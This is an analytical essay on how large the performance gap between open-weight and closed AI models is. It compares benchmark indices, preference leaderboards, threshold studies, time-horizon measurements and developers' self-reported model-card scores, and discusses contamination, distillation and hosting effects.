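Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of about three months (more exactly 3.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3) is an average over the period since January 2023. The average gap in points was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

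The May 2026 estimate of the gap was four months, or six under the stricter rule, and 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11 points. The evidence that the gap widened by a month is weak, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval. The estimates are also calculated differently. The earlier one averages over levels of capability across nearly three years, while the May 2026 one averages over the days of five months.

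Points published at different times are not quite comparable either. In October 2025, Epoch AI likened the 7-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which then had about 144 and 150 points. By May 2026, Epoch AI had more test results and was pooling each model's effort settings, and o3 had risen to 147. The gap between the two models had halved, although the models themselves had not changed.

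Another check is to convert the gap from points into months using the frontier's usual speed. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the frontier gains 8 points in about seven months, which is closer to the six months from the stricter rule than to the headline figure of four.

The published intervals for individual models can make the gap look less certain than it is. In May, the intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlapped. But the models share much of that uncertainty, because a change in the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks tends to raise or lower all the leading models' scores together. Epoch therefore compared the models within each simulated repetition of the analysis, which gave a narrower interval of 7 to 11 points for the average gap.

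Epoch AI had published no newer overall estimate by late November 2026, according to its list of work on open-weight models. Its later figures are for single subjects such as hacking. In a separate Epoch AI analysis, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. That average is longer than the open-weight lag over much the same period, even though the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. This is probably partly because the American company Meta made some of the leading open-weight models in 2023 and 2024.

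### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis' main index, the Intelligence Index, is simpler. The firm runs nine tests and takes a weighted average of the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1, the current version since November 2026:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | 15% |
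| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
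| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making answers up | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions on many subjects | 10% |

This has advantages over a statistical index. Anyone can see what goes into the total, and models take the same tests under the same conditions, so no comparison depends on a third model. But the weights are a matter of judgement, and not every part starts as a percentage. In AA-Briefcase, other AI models judge the submissions, partly by comparing them in pairs, and the results become a chess-style rating. Artificial Analysis turns that rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points on the full index. Different constants would change every model's total.

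The tests also keep changing, which is a larger problem for tracking a gap. Version 4.0 of the index, from January 2026, had ten tests. By the time version 5.0 came out in October, Artificial Analysis had removed each one, replaced it or moved to a new edition of it. It had good reason to, because models were saturating the old tests, but scores from different versions are not comparable.

The effect on the apparent gap can be large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on 17 June 2026, with version 4.1, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 60, a gap of 9 points. In late October, with version 5.0, the best downloadable model was 26 points behind the closed leader, which scored 58. The closed frontier had advanced in between, yet its top score fell, so the tests had also become much harder. We can't tell from these totals alone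 how much of the wider gap came from better closed models and how much from harder tests.

One remedy is to score old and new models on the same version of the index. Using version 4.1, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. This works well for recent models, but models from 2023 score so low on tests chosen for 2026 that their order is mostly noise.

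Artificial Analysis created the Progress Index to compare models released years apart. It uses item response theory (IRT) to put them on one consistent scale, which is why Raschka used it to measure lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Raschka therefore puts the two about three months apart.

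Raschka gives no margin of error, and the lags are less precise than a count of days suggests because the frontier moves in jumps. If Ergo had scored just below the model that led before Claude Fable 5, its lag would have started from that model's earlier release date.

### Votes instead of tests

Preference leaderboards such as Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, need no answer key. The ratings come from an equation very like the one-parameter model:

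chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The opponent's rating takes the place of the test's difficulty. A leaderboard of this kind can cover requests with no single right answer, such as writing a letter or designing a web page, and it has no fixed set of questions for developers to train on. But a vote records only which answer someone preferred. Most voters can judge whether an answer is clear and useful, but few will check a long proof or run a large program. Many everyday requests are also easy enough for both models to handle well, which pushes the votes towards an even split and the ratings closer together. Arena therefore probably understates differences between models on hard tasks.

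The best-known figure from Arena appears in Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Like Stanford's percentages for open-weight models, this is a percentage of an Arena rating, so it depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If the leader's rating was the 1,503 points that Stanford gives for the best closed model, the gap is about 40 points. By the equation above, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That lead is narrow, but the Chinese model could still be many months behind on difficult tests.

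Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows how much the measures can differ. It ranked first on Arena's leaderboard for building web interfaces with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to just-a-tourist's personal blog, *The Vanishing Moat*. On the Progress Index, it was about three months behind the frontier when its weights came out. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, notes that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put it exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, which have been seven months behind on average. Someone who builds websites might reasonably care most about the Arena result, but it is weak evidence of whether Kimi K3 had reached the frontier in general.

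### Whether one number can stand for many abilities

All these indices reduce a model's abilities to one number, so two models with the same number can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench than predicted. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data whose author found a second dimension, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness".

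When a model's scores are uneven across categories, its weighted average depends on the weights chosen. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on the general tests. The four categories count equally, so its total was 26. If knowledge work and the general tests counted for 40 per cent each and the other two for 10 per cent each, the total would be 32. With those weights reversed, it would be 20. Neither alternative is obviously less reasonable than equal weights, and the right choice depends on what the user needs.

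IRT seems to avoid this choice, but it has weights too, which follow from the data. In Epoch's version, a benchmark's influence on a model's score is roughly proportional to

α² p (1 − p) / s²

where α is the slope, p is the model's expected score and s is how noisy the benchmark is. Near the middle of the range, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML if the two were equally noisy, simply because its slope is steeper. A steep slope is a sign that a test separates models cleanly. It is not evidence that the test measures something important.

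Under the same formula, a test on which a model is expected to score 98 per cent has only about a thirteenth of the influence of one on which it is expected to score 50 per cent. Saturated tests therefore largely drop out, whereas in a weighted average they keep their full weight until somebody removes them. But very few tests may then determine the scores of the leading models. The blogger datamager, who applied IRT to Artificial Analysis' results, proposes that no test should carry more than 40 per cent of the measurement and that at least three tests should be harder than the frontier, compared with two at the time.

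The gap an index shows depends on which benchmarks it includes as well as how it weights them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored less than half as high on hacking. If other open-weight models have similar strengths and weaknesses, an index with many mathematics tests will show a smaller overall gap than one with many hacking tests.

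Developers can also tune their models to the tests in an index. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capability twice, once from benchmarks that major developers report and once from benchmarks they don't. Scores were 0.12 units higher on the first set, or roughly 3 ECI points, but the difference could easily be chance. Because the check pooled all the models, it can't rule out that only the open-weight models gained those 3 points, which would be large relative to an 8-point gap.

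#### Models with few results

Epoch AI requires at least four informative results before it scores a model. Since the switch to the Bayesian method, a result counts as informative if the score is between 10 and 90 per cent after adjusting for guessing and similar effects. New models often have fewer than four such results. When Epoch measured the gap in May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out for a month and still had no score. Including it would probably have changed the measured gap little, since CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6 was already slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch's scale.

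It is hard to predict which way a missing model would move the estimate. In October 2025, Epoch warned that the estimated gap was probably too large, because models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had no score yet and were likely to beat DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model with a score. gpt-oss-120b later scored 141, against 142 for DeepSeek-R1.

A model that meets the minimum can still have a very uncertain score. In the May data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, with an interval from 140 to 159. If that interval is taken at face value, the model could have been anywhere from 10 points below GPT-5 to slightly above GPT-5.5. Scores also depend on which results are available, and developers may publish only the tests on which their model did well. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish both good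 and bad results.

#### The case for a single number

Ho and colleagues treat capability as one number to see whether the simplest model would work, without claiming that it really is one number. They defend this choice on the grounds that the model predicts most results well. It accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in scores overall, and for an average of 81 per cent on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Knowing how an AI model did on mathematics and general knowledge helps a lot in predicting how it does on software. It would help much less if abilities were largely independent.

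This is a strong argument for using an index to follow progress over several years, but a weaker one for using it to compare two models a few months apart. The data range from models of 2023 to GPT-5, and newer models are better at almost everything, so any measure that separates old from new will predict much of the variation in scores, even if it can't rank models of similar age. The typical prediction error was about 10 percentage points, which for a model near the middle of the range is equivalent to about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML.

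Averaging over many tests reduces these errors, so an 8-point gap between the best open-weight and closed models is very unlikely to be noise, though a gap of 1 or 2 points between neighbouring models often could be. Averaging helps less if the errors for a whole group of models are in the same direction, for instance if many open-weight developers concentrate on the same kinds of test.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. These scores are more relevant for a single subject, but they will often be less precise because they can rest on as few as two informative benchmarks.

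## How the choice of tests changes the answer

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. How long open-weight developers took to match it depends on the tests. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same scores on several benchmarks in January 2025, 4.3 months later. On tests chosen by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to catch up, with a revised R1 in May 2025. On WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open-weight model had matched the o1 models after 11 months.

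The spread is just as wide for newer models. On Artificial Analysis' main index, yaroslavvb found DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. CAISI, whose tests include a private one for software, estimated that it was about eight months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

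### A clock for every score

The broadest comparison of public and private tests is *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Ihle, who also runs WeirdML, used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and took most of the results from Epoch AI's collection.

For each benchmark, Ihle set a series of threshold scores, usually 5 per cent apart. A clock starts when the first closed model crosses a threshold and stops when the first open-weight model does. DeepSeek-R1, for example, stopped several clocks that o1-preview had started 4.3 months earlier. Ihle counts clocks on the same benchmark as one if the same two models start and stop them, and leaves out clocks that are still running.

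This produced about 110 measurements, each dated to the release of the open-weight model. In May 2026 the smoothed gap was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

These figures tend to be higher than the backward-looking lags in earlier sections. A reader asked Ihle what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro officially scored 40 or 52 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro would match closed models from five months earlier, so its ordinary lag would be five months. But it would also be the first open-weight model to pass some lower thresholds, which closed models had crossed eight or nine months earlier, and those longer gaps would count too. Ihle includes them to treat all periods the same way, since gaps of that length existed until V4 Pro closed them. Ihle's "8 to 10 months" and Epoch AI's four months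 can therefore both be right. Comparing Ihle's results for public and private tests is safer, because Ihle measured both in the same way.

The method also assumes that every important model has taken every test, which is rarely true. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 therefore judged whether an untested model would have crossed it first. Ihle overruled some of these judgements, always to accept a measurement that Claude had rejected. The reasons are public, so others can check them, but the judgements are still guesses about how models would have done on tests they never took. Another judge might well have kept a different set of measurements.

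Luck also distorts the results, because the first model to pass a threshold is often one that happened to score a little above its true level. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to get a lucky score, and some lags may be measured from too early a date.

The quality of the scores varies as well, and not evenly between the two groups:

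| How the scores arose | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator, comparable settings | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly so, with a caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Largely self-reported or submitted, or not comparable | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

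Some of the difference between public and private tests may come from who reported the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight result that marked a catch-up with the frontier was reported by the model's own developer. If developers present their own models favourably, the gap on public tests will look too small.

The known flaws in private tests favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its questions. Testing closed models on ARC involves sending the questions to their developers' own services, while open-weight models usually receive them through other companies. If closed models benefited from this, the gap measured on private tests is too large. These errors would increase the difference between the two estimates, so the real difference may be less than the factor of two in the headline figures.

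Earlier results from WeirdML pointed in the same direction. Its tasks require a model to write working machine-learning code for unfamiliar data. The model gets five tries per run, and the best one counts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, from around August 2025, reports results on 19 of these tasks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's revised R1 came closer to o1 than the original R1 had, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek without surpassing it. The post tentatively concludes that the gap was not shrinking. WeirdML is also one of the eight private benchmarks in the larger study, so the two results are not independent.

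### Why the gap is wider on private tests

Contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data, could make the gap look narrower only if open-weight models gain more from it than closed models do. There is little evidence that they do. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons for dropping the software-repair benchmark, but the models OpenAI examined for contamination (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) were all closed.

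Comparing results on an old test and a new one of the same kind can help detect contamination. Epoch AI did this with the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and its 2026 sequel. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 per cent at the sequel's, which is easier. Prior knowledge of the old game therefore can't explain all of the model's success. If open-weight models' scores fell more than closed models' on new versions of old tests, that would be much better evidence of uneven contamination than any now available.

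Training aimed at known kinds of test seems a more plausible explanation. Developers can build practice environments (tasks with automatic scoring) that closely resemble a public benchmark without containing any of its questions. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and trailing companies, many of them Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Chinese developers can currently keep up on any test in a popular index that an environment can mirror. Lambert assumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, because they want to be seen as close behind.

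Some results fit this explanation. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing graphics, which no developer could have practised on. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even on those. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, this is suggestive at most. Lambert names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind, but adds that these models do unexpectedly well on countless obscure benchmarks, which would be surprising if they were good only at famous tests.

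Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might send thousands of programming problems to a closed model and train its own model on the answers, or use the closed model to grade its own model's work. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese developers, but nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation helps. scaling01 also found that the measured scores of Chinese models had risen faster than those of American models since about August to October 2025, and offers this as possible but weak evidence of distillation. Developers who are behind could also improve faster without distillation, because reproducing known advances is easier than making new ones.

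It is also unclear why distillation would help more on public tests than on private ones. It could if developers mostly asked closed models for help with problems like those in public tests. Distillation would then be one way of training for known tests, rather than a rival explanation. Lambert thinks people overrate distillation and underrate practice environments.

The last explanation is poor hosting, which would make the private figure the misleading one. Someone running a private test can't safely send the questions to a Chinese developer's own service, because the developer could keep them. METR, Epoch AI and Ihle therefore use other companies that host the open-weight models and promise not to store any data. These hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults that lower its scores. In 2025 METR had difficulty giving one Qwen model a larger token budget because the service was unreliable.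 The Decoder, reporting on an Epoch AI analysis of benchmarking, lists the choice of host among the factors that strongly affect scores. It also reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied between 74 and 80 per cent depending only on the test's settings, a range as large as many of the gaps in this field.

An evaluator could cheaply check whether hosting affects scores by running a public test through both the developer's own service and an outside host, then comparing the results. Until someone does this systematically, it is reasonable to think that open-weight models really are further behind on private tests than on public ones, mainly because of how developers choose their training tasks, but that hosting and the choice of benchmarks account for an unknown part of the difference.

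*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that keeping test data private did little to prevent saturation, whereas having experts select the material helped. This is limited evidence against private tests, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The study also measured how soon the best models become indistinguishable, not whether open-weight models do relatively better on published questions.

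### Shrinking, growing or flat

SemiAnalysis reached the opposite conclusion to Ihle about the trend. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and used separate tests for each. The tests for the first era include school mathematics and short programming problems. Those for the reasoning era include competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. For the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, they chose four tests of software engineering, research and office work. Within each era they scaled the results so that the best was 100 and gave each test equal weight in the average.

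Cloutier and colleagues then timed how long an open-weight model took to pass the closed model that began each era. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, scoring 86 points to 75.7. In the reasoning era, the first R1 started 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and the revised version closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

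That conclusion depends on the choice of reference models. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. With GPT-5.2 as the reference, the time open-weight developers needed to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 6, which is well short of halving. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from its release, and because GPT-5.2's higher scores didn't make it better to use. That is a fair judgement about products, but a lag in test scores should be measured from the model with the best score.

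The two studies nearly agree about 2026 but disagree about early 2025. For 2026, SemiAnalysis, which chose its tests partly for their popularity, finds lags of 4.8 and 6 months, close to Ihle's 4 to 6 months for public tests. For early 2025, Ihle counts the 4.3 months until the first R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores, while SemiAnalysis counts the 8.5 months until a version of R1 closed the whole gap on its combined score. As a result, the lag has grown since early 2025 by Ihle's measure and shrunk by SemiAnalysis'.

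The starting point matters in other data too. On Artificial Analysis' index, yaroslavvb found the widest gap, 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. Ihle found the narrowest gap with R1, which came out less than a month later.

A trend can also come from a single subject. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on one index and projected that the gap would close on the date in the title. Doubleword did not take this forecast seriously. It repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to only one or two, so they must have lost ground elsewhere. On 3 December, the gap was still about three months on the index that Raschka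 used.

The SemiAnalysis tests also show the limits of a good score. Cloutier and colleagues note that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

### Measuring tasks in working time

To calculate a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself.

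In June 2025 METR published results for six open-weight models, running each eight times on 131 tasks. DeepSeek's revised R1 had a horizon of 31 minutes, between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29 minutes) and the December 2024 version of o1 (39 minutes), so it was about six or seven months behind. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 64 minutes for R1 alone. METR also spent only about one working day on eliciting each model's abilities, less than for some earlier models, so the open-weight models may have been better than these results suggest.

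Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, reached 58 minutes, according to a reader's comment on Ihle's study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 54 minutes that February, and OpenAI's o4-mini reached 78 minutes in April. This puts K2 Thinking roughly seven to eight months behind, closer to Ihle's figure for private tests than to the one for public tests.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and got a much shorter lag of 4.4 months in September 2026. It found that the horizon was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But METR's list of updates includes no new open-weight model between November 2025 and May 2026, and the LessWrong user louismegatron found no Chinese model in METR's newer dataset. So Mozilla's estimate probably depends heavily on extending an old trend. The direct comparisons seem more trustworthy for the models they cover.

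METR's tasks are also becoming too easy for frontier models. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks can still show when an open-weight model reaches a time horizon of two or eight hours, but not how far ahead the best closed models are.

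### What a good set of tests needs

A test needs room above the best current score, and that room can disappear quickly. Scores on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

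The maximum score alone doesn't show how much room is left, because noise can hide real differences. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap's expected error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation = e^(−R²)

The result is near 1 if the leading models are indistinguishable and near 0 if they are clearly apart. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated by this measure, but that share depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions. If the first and fifth models score 90 and 86 per cent on a 400-question test, the formula treats it as a test of 20 questions and gives 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed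 much the same but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more useful than the count of saturated benchmarks.

Test questions should be unpublished, but secrecy makes errors in them harder for outsiders to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the share of problems with errors as 42 per cent. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Ihle (2026) shared the threshold study in late May, before the correction, so two of its eight private benchmarks still contained these errors. Wrong answers in the key probably lower good models' scores, but their effect on a lag measured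 in months is hard to predict.

Outside review is a partial remedy. Epoch AI now audits benchmarks and, where it has enough information, grades them as verified or flawed. Of the eight benchmarks whose results it announced in late October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four, according to *The Epoch Brief*. These eight may not be typical, but a comparison that uses many benchmarks is likely to include some flawed ones.

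One evaluator should run all the models, with the same scaffold and the same limits on tokens and attempts. The comparison can still be unfair, because a scaffold designed around one model can lower another's score. To address this, METR adjusts its scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before running the main set. For open-weight models, the evaluator should also compare the host's results with those from the developer's own service, using questions that are already public.

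A comparison needs both short questions and long tasks. Short questions cost little to run, so an evaluator can use hundreds of them and measure small differences. Long tasks are closer to real work but expensive to run, and a few of them can decide the result. Tests with long inputs also matter, because they can reveal differences that short questions would miss. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Mozilla lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 41 per cent.

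Finally, the tests should use the languages and the kinds of work the model is for. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 44 were only in English, even though they had searched for multilingual ones to fill gaps. A model built for Korean hospitals or Swiss public offices could score far behind the frontier on such tests and still be the better choice for its users, or score close to it and fail at the work. Translating an English test helps only a little, because the translation keeps the original's assumptions about law, schooling and everyday life. It is better to have people who do the work write new tasks in their own language.

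## What developers report about their own models

The first scores for a new model almost always come from its developer. On release day, the developer publishes a table with its own model in one column, a few rivals in the others and a benchmark in each row. The scores were often produced by different people at different times with different software, although the table looks like the result of one experiment.

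The developer chooses the benchmarks, the rival models, how long each model may reason, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Most scores are "pass@1", the success rate on a single attempt. But Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* (the description published with the model's weights) reports its score on ZeroBench, a visual test, as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

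A developer can run rival models itself or copy the scores their makers published. Copied scores usually reflect settings that suit each model, but those settings differ between models. Rerunning every model makes the settings the same, but a scaffold built for one model may lower another's score.

### Level on average, behind on most tests

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models on 22 tests. On the 20 tests where V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both have percentage scores, V4 Pro averages 1 point higher, but Opus 4.6 scores higher on 13 of the 21 tests that both models took. V4 Pro's average lead comes from two tests of short factual questions, where it scores 12 and 8 points higher. Without those two, the average difference is zero. The average difference between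 V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 is also about zero, over 15 tests.

The table therefore puts V4 Pro near both models. DeepSeek is more cautious in its own summary, where it estimates that V4 Pro is three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI, which had fixed its tests in advance, put the overall lag at about eight months.

DeepSeek could hardly have included GPT-5.5 in its table at launch, since it came out within a day of V4 Pro, but the table also omits Claude Opus 4.7, another newer rival. On Artificial Analysis' index at the time, V4 Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*.

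DeepSeek reports that its coding tests used an in-house scaffold with a command line and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps. For mathematics, it gave V4 Pro a prompt asking for a rigorous proof as well as an answer. The effort setting made a large difference on the hardest problems. On a mathematics test called Apex, V4 Pro scored 38 per cent at maximum effort and 27 per cent one level down.

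The settings used for rival models are less clear. DeepSeek mentions rerunning closed models for only two tests, both with inputs of a million tokens, so that all models had the same configuration. On those tests, V4 Pro scored 9 or 10 points below Opus 4.6 and 7 or 8 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 has no score on either because its service failed to answer many of DeepSeek's queries.

Scores on the same benchmark can depend on the set-up. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reports 80.6 per cent for V4 Pro and 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. CAISI ran both models in the same scaffold with a token limit and got 74 per cent for V4 Pro and 79 per cent for Opus 4.6. CAISI thinks differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets probably explain why its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Its score for V4 Pro has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the wider gap it found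 may be partly due to chance.

DeepSeek also had people compare answers from V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model had written which. It reports that V4 Pro won or tied 63 per cent of the time, which it calls a "non-loss rate". If each task counts once, V4 Pro lost 11 of the 30, so if nine or more were ties, Opus 4.6 won more often than it lost. In the same report, V4 Pro lost to the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest Chinese writing prompts, winning 46 per cent of comparisons to Opus 4.5's 52 per cent.

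### Copied scores and a change of scaffold

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI quotes the company's claim that the model's coding ability is "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar numbers of tokens. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, has a column for Opus 4.8 but none for Opus 4.7, so it can't confirm the lower half of that claim. These are its coding results:

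| Coding test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2's score relative to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 90% |
| NL2Repo | 48.9 | 69.7 | 50.7 | 70% |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 58 | 70 | 80% |
| ProgramBench | 63.7 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 89% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus-2 scaffold | 81.0 | 85 | 84 | 95% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, "best reported" scaffold | 82.7 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 105% |
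| FrontierSWE ("dominance" score) | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 99% |
| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 | 92% |
| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 50% |

GLM-5.2's scores range from half of Opus 4.8's to slightly higher than Opus 4.8's. GLM-5.2 trails in the first Terminal-Bench row but leads in the second, for which Z.ai ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software, with no time limit and twice the usual output cap. The second row lists 78.9 as Opus 4.8's "best reported" score, which cannot be its best because it has 85 in the first row. If we compare each model's higher Terminal-Bench score, Opus 4.8 leads by 2.3 points.

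Outside groups ran the last three tests, which include both a near-tie and GLM-5.2's worst relative result. The comparison with Opus 4.7 also has some outside support. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench, which requires a model to improve smaller models by training them.

Z.ai seems to have copied some of its rivals' scores. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears in both companies' tables on eight of the same tests, and on seven of them the scores match to the decimal. Where the two companies' figures differ, the difference can be larger than the gap being measured. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition, Z.ai gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.3 per cent and DeepSeek gives it 94.7. GLM-5.2 scored 92.5, which is above Z.ai's figure for Gemini but below DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's table also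 gives the older GLM-5.1 a higher score on this test than Z.ai does (89.4 against 82.6), so a competitor's rerun doesn't always lower a model's score.

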